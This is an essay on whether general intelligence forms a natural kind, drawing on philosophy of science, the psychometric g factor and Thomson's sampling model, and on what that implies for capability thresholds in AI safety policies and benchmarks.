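# Is General Intelligence a Natural Kind, and What Follows for AI Capability Thresholds

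## What the question means and why it matters for thresholds

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to do well at many different mental tasks. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and some leaders of AI companies now say that machines have it. Whether the name refers to one thing is a question about natural kinds. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised, so people can expect what they learn about some members to hold for others. Jade is a standard example of a name that seemed to refer to a natural kind but did not.

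Jade is two minerals, though it was thought to be one until the 1860s. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron. Both are hard and often green, but they differ in density. A cubic centimetre of jadeite weighs about 3.3 grams and one of nephrite about 3, so a jeweller who measures the density of one jade bangle may be wrong to expect the same figure from the next, however careful the measurement.

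In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1992) asks the reader to imagine that millions of green samples support the statement "jade is green", and that the records then turn out to show that every sample was jadeite. The samples still confirm that jadeite is green, but they no longer support the statement about jade, because they have no bearing on nephrite, the other kind of jade. "Jade is green" lacks projectibility. A category is projectible when it supports reliable inference from observed cases or features to unobserved ones. A generalisation can be true without this. Emptying a pocket may prove that all the coins in it are copper, but no coin along the way gives a reason to expect the next one to be copper.

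Ignoring the problem would let us confirm claims about things nobody had examined. Suppose observation has confirmed that all Fs are G. Each observed F is also "F or H", whatever H is. If those cases confirmed "everything that is F or H is G", they would also confirm "all Hs are G". If F is human test-takers and H is language models, a century of human test data would confirm claims about how models behave before anyone had tested one. A category joined by "or" can still support inference if its members are alike in the respects that matter. Emeralds are either African or non-African, and findings about the African stones carry over to the others because the two groups are alike in those respects. Jadeite and nephrite differ in the respects that matter, so findings about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

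Most groupings that people could invent don't let us predict anything about their members beyond the properties that define the group. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, gives the example of round and green things, which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. These share only their shape and colour, whereas someone who learns that an animal is a dog can predict a good deal about it. The word "natural" is slightly misleading, since it suggests that nothing man-made could qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) points out that vitamin C made in a laboratory is still an instance of a natural kind. Likewise, being built by engineers does not by itself exclude AI systems from a kind that includes human minds.

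AI systems might fall outside the kind because of how they work. Kim applied the jade argument to minds, using pain as his example. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If that regularity holds because of how human brains are wired, nobody should expect it to hold for Martians with quite different wiring. Kim concluded that psychological categories spanning differently built creatures may be no more scientific than jade, which is two different minerals. *Emergence Unscathed*, a published reply, rejects that conclusion outright. The dispute is about whether a general science of minds is possible, but a weaker lesson holds either way. Most of what psychologists know about how mental abilities go together comes from studying humans, and it may not hold for AI systems, so it has to be tested on them.

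### Three things called general intelligence

The checking is harder because people use "general intelligence" for at least three different things.

In psychology, general intelligence usually means a dimension on which individuals differ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that summarises what their scores share. It ranks people against each other. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) stress that g therefore describes the population sampled and does not measure how general any one agent is.

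The phrase can also mean versatility, one mind's capacity to handle many different tasks. This needs no comparison with anyone else, but it is hard to measure, as an example from the same paper shows. Two agents attempt six tasks of four items each, and both get 15 of the 24 items right. The first gets at least one item right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. Sorting the items by difficulty shows that the second agent, which looks less versatile from its task scores, is reliable on everything easy and does much worse on hard items. The first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and gets every item in one subject area wrong, including the easy ones. Its task scores didn't show this weakness because those items were spread across the tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore define generality as covering all tasks up to a given difficulty, and distinguish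 it from capability, which depends on how much an agent can do across all difficulties. On a letter-series test, they found a person who was more general but less capable than a computer program.

"General intelligence" can also mean human-like breadth, the ability to do the range of things people do about as well as people do them. This sense is the closest to how the term is used in most talk about AI.

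A population can have a general factor without any versatile members, and its members can be versatile without a general factor. Suppose some pocket calculators differ only in speed, and someone gives them timed tests in addition, division and square roots. The faster calculators do better on every test, so the scores correlate and a single general factor summarizes them very well, even though none of the calculators can read a sentence. Now suppose there are a hundred exact copies of one person who can cook, argue a case and keep accounts. Their scores don't vary apart from luck, so there is no general factor to find, yet each copy is as versatile as the original. We therefore can't infer how much a system can do from a strong g in its population, or infer from one system's versatility that abilities rise and fall together across systems.

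A system can also be versatile without matching the breadth of human abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, holds that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, because users could ask them for an open-ended range of things. By that standard, machines had general intelligence years ago, even though they plainly did not match people. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the term AGI before companies took it up, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

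The human-level standard is also imprecise. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define anything exactly, because people vary enormously in education, culture and access to tools, and because nobody has fixed which tasks count, how to combine them, or how much time and equipment the humans and the AI may each use. This is a fair objection to using the term in a theorem. It is weaker once someone specifies the comparison, such as the standard a particular employer expects of its staff, but the result then applies only to that employer's work.

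Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, raise a more radical doubt about versatility by denying that it belongs to an agent alone. They argue that changing the surroundings generally changes the performance too, so the thing that is intelligent is the agent together with its context. A result from September 2026 fits this point. ARC-AGI-3 tests a system by placing it in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaving it to work out the goal. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% inside the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, takes the lower score as closer to the model's own ability and the higher one as that of a tuned system. Both scores are genuine. They do not show that Barack and Jaegle are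 right to say intelligence defies comparison, but they do mean that a score is incomplete without a description of its set-up.

### AGI, thresholds and the inference between them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with broad ability, usually compared with human ability, but definitions conflict beyond that. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as 吴 recounts, describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) requires a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. A machine could conceivably do most paid work from what it had already learned and still adapt poorly to anything new. It would then meet OpenAI's definition but not the survey's.

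When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of the AGI era. Within days Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Just before the release, OpenAI had announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). That level is a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of AI ability at which a company or a law requires new safeguards, tests or permissions.

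A threshold of this kind need not mark a sudden change in the world, as the boiling point of water does. A company could set its cybersecurity threshold a little higher or lower without making a factual mistake. But the threshold depends on an inference that could be factually wrong. Evaluators can run only a limited number of tests, and they have to infer from the results what a model could do outside them, because the safeguards have to cope with that too.

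Even an inference within one ability, such as from practice break-ins to attacks on real networks, can fail. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, overstate what models do at work, including that test-makers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train to the test. The authors' employer, the research group Epoch AI, tried models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and research planning. The leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI ability.

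Inferring one ability from another, such as office work from mathematics or biology from programming, is a longer step. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a very hard mathematics test and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test built around office procedures. These scores are only weak evidence that the two abilities don't go together, because percentages on different tests share no common scale, and the second test may simply be harder. Comparing rival models on the same tests avoids this problem. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index, 166 to 164. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed Astra five points below Fable 5.1 on another general index. So among the best models, which one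 ranks as more intelligent overall can depend on which tests the index includes. But these are small gaps between two very strong models, and they are compatible with abilities rising together across the whole range from weak models to strong ones.

Whether AI systems' abilities tend to improve together, and why, matters a great deal to anyone writing a safety policy. If they do, a company can use one broad score as a warning of many dangers. When the score rose, it could tighten its defences against both cyberattacks and weapons design, even before it had a good test for each. If they don't, the same score could mislead the company. A model with a middling score might be exceptionally good at designing pathogens, while a model with a high score might be harmless in that respect and face costly restrictions unnecessarily. The company would then need a separate test for each danger, and it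 would have no warning of a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

Philosophers of science have three main accounts of what a kind is, and each gives a different reason for trusting or distrusting that single score. On the essentialist account, the members of a kind share one underlying property that makes them members and explains their other features. The cluster account requires only a set of properties that tend to occur together because causes keep them together. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies this account to AGI. On the conventional account, people set the boundaries of a grouping to suit their purposes and could have drawn them elsewhere without error.

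## Essence, cluster or convention: three accounts of kinds

### Essences

The essentialist account fits chemistry best, and its usual example is gold. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, and no atom of any other element does. The number of protons fixes how many electrons a neutral atom has, and the arrangement of those electrons explains many of the metal's familiar properties, including its colour and resistance to tarnish. On this account, having 79 protons is the essence of gold. It is necessary and sufficient for being gold, and it explains why the familiar properties occur together.

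The modern version of the account comes from two American philosophers, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Kripke thought that if the yellow look of gold turned out to be an optical illusion, we would admit a mistake about its colour rather than conclude that there was no gold. Being yellow therefore isn't what makes something gold. But a metal that looked just like gold and had a different atomic number would be something else. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid in its lakes that nobody could tell from water by looking or tasting. The liquid is not H2O but a quite different compound, which he called XYZ. He thought it obvious that this liquid is not water.

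If they are right, people can use the name of a kind competently for centuries without knowing its essence. People traded gold long before anyone had heard of protons. An essentialist about general intelligence could likewise admit that nobody yet knows what general intelligence is, and still hold that the name refers to something definite.

To show that a category is a kind on the essence account, someone has to find a property that every member has and every non-member lacks, and show that it produces the other features. The kind should also have a sharp boundary. Chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom falls between them. If a kind meets these requirements, inferences from one member to another are very safe. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold can expect the same figure from the next.

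Kripke and Putnam relied heavily on intuition, and critics have attacked them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Salmon showed that Putnam's kind of argument needs a hidden premise that is already essentialist: that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Defenders can reply that they don't need to derive essentialism from a theory of how words refer, because the intuition that XYZ isn't water is convincing by itself. That intuition may be weaker than they think. Khalidi describes experiments in which adults refused to call tea water, although they believed it was almost entirely H2O, but accepted sewer water as water, although they thought it contained much less H2O. These experiments are evidence about how people use a word, however, and don't affect how useful atomic numbers are to chemists.

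Biological species are harder for essentialists to explain. Kripke and Putnam treated tigers much as they treated gold, but biologists have found no stretch of genes that all and only the members of a species share, and evolution can remove almost any visible trait without creating a new species. Some essentialists have replied that the essence of a species is its ancestry, so an animal is a cat because it descends from earlier cats. On this view, an animal exactly like a cat would not be a cat if it had evolved on another planet. This gives species an essence, but shared descent only makes shared features likely. Applied to intelligence, the view would also exclude machines by definition, since no AI system descends from the animals in which intelligence evolved.

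Michael Devitt locates the essence inside the organism. He argues that some underlying property, probably largely genetic, must explain why generalisations about a species hold, and asks what else could. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, replies that there is no reason to expect a single explanation for every case in which properties occur together.

### Clusters

Richard Boyd, another American philosopher, proposed a cluster account instead, in which a kind consists of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. He called this a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other conditions within limits.

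Species are his main example. Members of a species interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar pressures from their surroundings, which keeps them alike without making them identical. For example, very few people are taller than 2.5 metres. A faulty pituitary gland can make someone grow well beyond the normal range, but the condition brings other serious disorders and often an early death, so people who have it tend to leave fewer children and extreme height stays rare. A very tall person is still human, because on this account a member can lack any one of the typical properties. The boundary of the kind can also be vague.

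Boyd included the mechanisms because properties can occur together by chance, and a chance pattern, like the pocketful of copper coins, gives no reason to expect the next case to fit. So to show that a set of abilities forms a cluster kind, researchers have to establish that the abilities have occurred together so far and find a mechanism that keeps them together, so that exceptions stay rare or don't last.

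Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, wrote that Boyd's theory was "becoming the received view" among philosophers of science, but complained that it neglects many of the kinds scientists use. The theory's defenders had presented it as a middle way between essence and convention. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention comes back in when someone has to say which mechanism defines the kind. For example, people catch HIV in several ways, but it then damages the immune system in much the same way. A doctor choosing a treatment and an official planning prevention both attend to real causes, but the doctor has reason to group these patients together, while the official has reason to split them by how they caught the virus.

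Craver adds that researchers must decide when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one stops and another starts. A person and a language model seem to share a mechanism if we describe them simply as systems that improve through experience, but they plainly don't if we describe living neurons and computer chips in detail. Whether they belong to one kind may then depend on how much detail we think is relevant. Boyd's theory can't easily settle that, because if two mechanisms are alike when a single kind of mechanism explains them both, we still have to decide what counts as a single kind of mechanism.

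In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi replies that human interests only select which causes we look at and do not shape the causes themselves. This seems right, since the prevention official can still be wrong, for instance if the split does not help predict who will catch the virus next. But it does not show that there is a single correct grouping, because two investigators with different purposes could sort the same AI systems differently without either being mistaken.

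Slater responds by dropping the mechanism from the definition. He points out that having a mechanism is not enough. A thermostat is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep a room at a steady temperature if the wiring keeps failing. Nor does a kind always need a mechanism. It may simply be a basic law that an up quark's particular spin, charge and mass go together. And even when natural selection is slowly splitting a species, because individuals at both extremes do better than those in the middle, its members may remain similar enough for an ecologist or a doctor to rely on for a long time.

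What Slater requires instead is "cliquish stability". Suppose that Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim always go around together. Anyone who spots Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can expect to find Sarah and Tim there too. To put this more exactly, let C be a cluster of properties {P, Q, R, S, T}, and let a sub-cluster Cᵢ be some of them, such as {P, Q, R}. Having C means having a good many of the five, not necessarily all. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for many of its sub-clusters,

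Pr(x has C | x has Cᵢ) is high,

and if this would still be so under any relevant change in circumstances that is consistent with the laws of nature, and under further changes on top of that one.

Whether we can rely on traits continuing to occur together depends on which changes are relevant. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, who reports a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. If so, it is an accident of history, because the small group that crossed from Siberia happened not to include anyone with the gene variant for type B. With slightly different weather twelve thousand years ago, the group might have been different. An emergency doctor can ignore that possibility, since nothing that happens in the hospital could change who crossed. People who test AI systems have less to rely on, because a developer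 can change the training data next month or train a model intensively on a single skill, and two abilities that occurred together in every earlier model may then no longer do so.

An account of kinds that leaves out causes altogether has trouble justifying predictions about newly discovered properties. If biologists find a new protein in one person's liver cells, they expect to find it in other people's, because they believe that much the same process built all of those cells. A stable cluster of known properties does not, by itself, justify that expectation. Khalidi therefore keeps the causes and gives up only the stricter parts of Boyd's theory. He sees kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties, or small sets of them, that are linked as causes and effects to many others. Gold's atomic number is one example, but the central properties don't have to be microscopic. They can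 also be functions or relations to the surroundings, and they can form a loose cluster that no member has in full.

Slater's and Khalidi's accounts require different evidence. Researchers could look for Slater's kind of cluster by collecting scores from many systems, trained in many ways, and checking whether some scores still predict the rest. To find one of Khalidi's nodes, they would also need evidence about causes, which they could get most directly by changing one ability and seeing which others change with it.

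### Conventions

Conventionalists think that scientific categories are like cuts of beef. American and British butchers cut up a cow along different lines, and neither group is mistaken about cows, an example from Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023). Weak conventionalists hold that nature may have divisions of its own but that our categories probably miss them, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Locke. Strong conventionalists hold that nature has no such divisions. We can test whether a particular category is conventional by asking whether we could move its boundary without getting anything wrong.

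Strong conventionalists have difficulty explaining why some categories support much better predictions than others. Chemists who sort substances by element can predict how they will react, and nobody has managed that by sorting them alphabetically. Realists say it would be a fluke if such successful categories corresponded to nothing in the world. Conventionalists can answer that scientists have often been confident about categories they later gave up. Chemists once believed in a gas called phlogisticated air, and physicians sorted people by four bodily humours. These cases justify caution about current science, but they give strong conventionalism little support, since chemists gave up phlogisticated air because of the evidence against it and not because of a change of custom.

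The philosopher Ian Hacking made a related point with two categories that people invented. "Child abuse" came into use among paediatricians in Denver in 1961. "Satanic ritual abuse" spread later, and an inquiry in the 1990s found no evidence to substantiate any of the cases reported in Britain. Both ideas had a social history, but only child abuse turned out to have real cases.

A category can also rest on convention and still be projectible. Marriage exists only because societies have rules about it, yet Khalidi points out that in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. But stipulation alone doesn't make a category projectible. If a company defined "AGI" as any system scoring above 90% on a certain test, that definition would settle which systems were AGI, but the company could easily be wrong to expect them to be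 good at anything else.

John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, defends a view he calls promiscuous realism, which accepts that there are many legitimate ways to sort things but denies that this makes the resulting kinds conventional. Gardeners count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, while botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*. Even biologists disagree about what a species is. Some define it as a population whose members interbreed, which excludes organisms that reproduce asexually, while others define it as a line of descent, which includes them. For Dupré, these groupings cut across each other and are all real. Our interests determine which grouping we use, but whether an organism belongs to it depends on facts about the organism.

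*How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* extends this thought to practical, political and ethical aims, and argues that the best account of a kind's boundaries depends on the aim it serves. Something similar could well be true of AI systems. A regulator might group models by whether they could help a novice make a pathogen, and an employer by whether they could run an office. We could perhaps predict a good deal about a model from its membership in either group, even if we could predict very little from its being a "generally intelligent system".

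Classifying people raises a problem that classifying minerals does not, because people react to being classified. Hacking called such categories interactive kinds and gave multiple-personality disorder as an example. Believing that the condition exists, and that certain people have it, helps produce people who fit the description. AI systems are somewhere between people and minerals, since the companies that build them react even if the systems do not. Once customers and investors treat a test as the sign of general intelligence, developers have a reason to train for it, and a high score may no longer indicate the abilities that used to come with it.

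### Is intelligence the wrong sort of thing to be a kind?

All of these accounts concern groupings with members, but intelligence, as psychologists usually measure it, is a matter of degree. The psychologist Nick Haslam holds that natural kinds are categories, not dimensions. In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, Serpico (2018) doubts that we need to treat human intelligence as a kind at all, finds Haslam's point convincing, and compares intelligence with height. Everyone has some height, but nobody thinks that things with height form a kind. Similarly, it may make sense to ask whether depression is a natural kind, but it makes little sense to ask that of low mood, which can be one symptom of depression.

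Haslam's objection is fair as a point about the word "kind", but it leaves open whether general intelligence is a natural quantity. Temperature has no members either, yet it is real. Many laws of nature are about quantities, whatever kinds of object have them. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, concerns mass and distance. Similarly, two positively charged objects repel each other whether they are atomic nuclei or balloons. Few people would say that a nucleus and a charged balloon belong to the same kind, but we can still use experiments on some charged objects to predict how others will behave. So a quantity can be projectible even if the objects that have it belong to different kinds.

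Temperature illustrates what that would take. A mercury thermometer depends on a liquid expanding and an electronic one may depend on a metal's resistance to current, yet the two agree closely. The reading also predicts things the thermometer does not measure, such as which way heat will flow when two objects touch. This works even for objects as different as a brick and a bowl of soup, which will pass no net heat between them if both are at 60°C.

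A decathlon score is also a single number that summarizes real performances, but it depends on a points table that officials could revise. Two athletes with 8,000 points each may have quite different strengths, so the total is a poor guide to how far either can throw a discus. If general intelligence is like temperature, two systems with the same score should do about equally well on new tasks, however differently they work inside. If it is more like a decathlon score, the number may still be useful for ranking systems, but anyone worried about a particular ability would have to test that ability separately.

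A trait that seems to come in degrees may also have a real category behind it. To check for this, the psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric analysis, a family of statistical methods for telling categories from dimensions. In one version, researchers rank people by their score on one symptom and divide the ranking in two at every possible point. At each division, they compare the two groups' average scores on a second symptom. If the sample contains two distinct types of people, the difference is greatest near the boundary between them, whereas a continuum produces no such peak in the middle of the range.

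Psychologists have often used these methods to study mental disorders, although Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) found in *Categories or dimensions?* that their use on autism, ADHD and language disorders was still limited. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports a continuum and explains why this matters in practice. Researchers can try to find the boundary of a real category, but on a continuum they have to justify a cut-off by something outside the diagnosis, such as which patients a treatment helps.

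### Boiling points and fevers

Even a natural quantity may have no natural thresholds in the range that people care about. The boiling point of water is an example of a natural threshold. When someone heats a pan of water at sea level, its temperature rises to about 100°C and then stays there while the added heat turns the liquid into vapour. The number 100 is a convention of the Celsius scale, but the threshold is natural because the water's behaviour changes at that point, and anyone with a thermometer could discover it. A natural threshold can still vary with conditions, and water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower.

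Many doctors count 38°C as a fever. Nothing special happens in the body between 37.9°C and 38°C. A hospital could choose a lower cut-off for patients with weak immune systems, for whom a missed infection would be more dangerous, without making a mistake about human bodies. But not every cut-off would work. One of 36°C would classify most healthy people as having a fever, and one of 43°C would detect fevers far too late to help anyone.

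Psychiatrists have changed a convention of this sort for intelligence. They used to grade intellectual disability by IQ, with scores between 50 and 70 counted as mild and scores below 20 as profound. The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual instead grades severity by how well a person copes with everyday life. This change did not require discovering that the old boundary between mild and moderate disability was in the wrong place.

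An AI capability threshold can work well as a conventional cutoff, like the temperature that counts as a fever, provided that its measure tracks the danger. A natural threshold would also help a company know where to look, but it is easy to imagine one where none exists. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with independent probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect run. The model then passes with probability p¹⁰. As p goes from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the pass rate rises from 11% to 35% to 90%, even though the underlying skill improves only modestly each time. A natural threshold should appear at about the same level of ability under different scoring methods.

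### What evidence would decide

Accounts of kinds have already been tested on psychiatric disorders, a difficult case. In *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) concluded that the essence account fits chemical elements and some inherited diseases but not psychiatric disorders, which have many causes and unclear boundaries. They also thought that treating the disorders as products of culture leaves out the physiology that patients share.

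The most familiar evidence about general intelligence is that people who score well on one test tend to score well on others. This alone can't settle which account is right, because we would expect it from a single essence and also from a cluster with several causes. The table lists findings that would better distinguish the accounts. Cluster kinds have two rows because Slater does not require a cluster to have a cause, and the last row covers the possibility that general intelligence is a quantity with no members.

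| Account of general intelligence | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Essentialist | One property is present in all generally intelligent systems and absent from all others, and changing it changes all their abilities | Systems with the same broad abilities have no relevant property in common that explains them |
| Cluster with causes (Boyd, Khalidi) | Abilities usually occur together, and researchers can identify the causes that link them | Researchers can change any one ability and leave the rest as they were |
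| Stable cluster (Slater) | Some abilities predict the rest, and still do so for new systems and new training methods | The predictions fail when developers change how they train their systems |
| Many real groupings (Dupré) | Several groupings cut across one another, and each predicts well for its own purpose | One grouping predicts best for every purpose |
| Pure stipulation | Moving the boundary makes no difference to what anyone can predict | Systems inside the boundary reliably share abilities that the definition does not mention |
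| Natural quantity | Different sets of tests give matching results, and systems with equal scores do equally well on new tasks, however they work inside | The order of the systems depends on which tests go into the score and how much each one counts |

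## The general factor in human test scores and its rival explanations

Around 1900, psychologists measured how finely people could tell apart two weights or two musical notes, and critics complained that this had nothing to do with intelligence in ordinary life. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) tested this criticism by comparing children's performance on sensory tests with their examination results and with how clever their teachers thought them.

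His clearest results came from a preparatory school for boys. The table gives the correlations among four school subjects, musical ability and skill at telling pitches apart. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
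| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. The boys' ability to tell pitches apart even correlated more strongly with their marks in classics than with their musical ability. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold, and they have since found it in many populations and with very different tests.

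With one exception, the numbers also shrink or stay level as the eye moves down or to the right. A single common factor would explain this. Suppose each test depends on the factor to some degree, gᵢ, and the correlation between two tests is the product of those degrees:

rᵢⱼ = gᵢ × gⱼ

If one general factor explains the correlations between tests, and classics depends on it more than mathematics does, then classics should correlate more strongly than mathematics with every other test, and by the same ratio. The ratio is 1.24 for French and music and 1.22 for English, but 1.47 for pitch.

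Spearman also wanted to know whether the factor common to the sensory tests was the same as the factor common to the measures of intelligence. Measurement error weakens correlations, so he corrected for it by dividing the correlation between two groups of measures by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the average correlations within each group. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated 0.52 with the woman's, while his rounds correlated 0.74 with one another and hers 0.36. The corrected correlation is 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is right because they had aimed at the same bands.

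The same formula gave 1.01 for a village school and 1.04 for the preparatory school. No true correlation can exceed 1, so these figures contain some error. The preparatory school's results for pitch and music also came from only 22 boys. By modern methods, a correlation of 0.40 in a group that size has a standard error of about 0.18. Spearman nevertheless concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists have argued since then about whether it is one function or a group.

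### How psychologists extract g

Suppose a large group of people take five tests, and every pair of tests correlates 0.5. A psychologist rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 5. The psychologist then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from person to person, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Because the correlations are all equal, each test gets the same weight, 1/√5.

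The plain sum of the five scores has a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15, because each of the twenty ordered pairs of tests adds 0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1/√5 divides that variance by five and leaves 3. The first component therefore accounts for 3/5 of the total variance. For k tests that all correlate r, its share is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60%.

The other 40% is spread evenly over four more dimensions. The first component's share depends partly on the number of tests. Five tests with no correlation would still give a first component with 20% of the variance, and twenty tests that correlate 0.5 would give one with 52.5%. Factor analysis separates the variance the tests share from the variance specific to each. In the five-test example, it would give every test a loading of about 0.71 on g, which means g would account for half of each test's variance (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

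If all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component always gives every test a positive weight. A general dimension therefore follows from these positive correlations, known as the positive manifold, but its size is informative. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. It also predicts school results, job performance, income and health.

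If g depended mainly on which tests a psychologist chose, different batteries of tests should produce different versions of it. In 2004, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues reported that three batteries taken by one group of people gave completely correlated g factors. *Still just 1 g* (2008) describes a repeat of the study with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries contained few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity, yet most of the correlations between their g factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, and the lowest correlation was 0.77. That test has only four tasks, all puzzles about completing patterns, so a battery probably has to be varied to measure the usual g.

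The g from cognitive tests matches the g from tests of school learning less closely. Kaufman (2012) examined two large sets of American test data, one covering 4,969 children and teenagers. The two factors correlated 0.83 on average, so they shared about 70% of their variance.

Some tests also correlate more closely than g alone would predict. Spearman himself found that what two Latin tests had in common correlated only 0.86 with what two French tests had in common, so each pair also measured something specific to its language. CHC theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, organises such findings into a hierarchy, with many narrow skills at the bottom and broad abilities above them. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they have acquired through learning. Carroll put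 g at the top, but Horn doubted that it belonged there. Conway and colleagues call CHC an excellent model of which scores correlate, but they deny that it is a psychological theory, because it does not explain what happens in the mind of someone taking a test.

The general factor, g, is very well established as a summary of the correlations among test scores. The common-cause reading goes further and holds that one real property of a mind produces those correlations. Spearman thought this property was a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, working memory, brain size and the functioning of mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) points out that none has won general acceptance as the single cause.

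On the common-cause reading, g makes test scores rise together, as temperature does with the readings of several thermometers. But g could instead merely summarize the scores, like a cost-of-living index, which rises when prices rise but does not cause the increase. *What Is IQ?* takes this second view of IQ. To be tenable, the view needs another explanation for why test scores correlate, and psychologists have proposed at least three.

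### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, made the first serious attempt. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, argued from dice, partly to keep psychological controversy out of it. Throw a handful of dice and add up the score. Then leave half of them lying, throw the others again and add up the new score. Over many repetitions the two totals correlate 0.5, because they have half their dice in common. If two throws share l dice, and have m and k dice of their own, the correlation is

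r = l/√((l + m)(l + k)).

Thomson designed ten imaginary tests using 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five, so the tests had no general factor. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys, and the resulting scores met Spearman's criterion for a general factor. The theoretical correlations between the tests differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a design that did contain a general factor, and Thomson estimated that it would take at least a thousand people to begin to tell the two designs apart. He added that this did not disprove general ability, but meant that Spearman's calculations had not settled whether it exists.

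Spearman correctly objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. In later versions of the theory, Thomson left them to chance. He supposed that the mind has a large pool of N independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests that each draw on half the pool use N/2 bonds apiece and share about N/4, so their correlation is (N/4)/(N/2) = 0.5. If two tests draw on proportions p and q of the pool, their correlation is √(pq).

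This model can account for the near-identical g factors found with different batteries. If two batteries each have twenty tests, and each test draws on a random half of the pool of bonds, the batteries' total scores correlate at 20/21, or about 0.95. Twenty random halves cover the pool fairly evenly, so both totals come close to measuring the average quality of a person's bonds.

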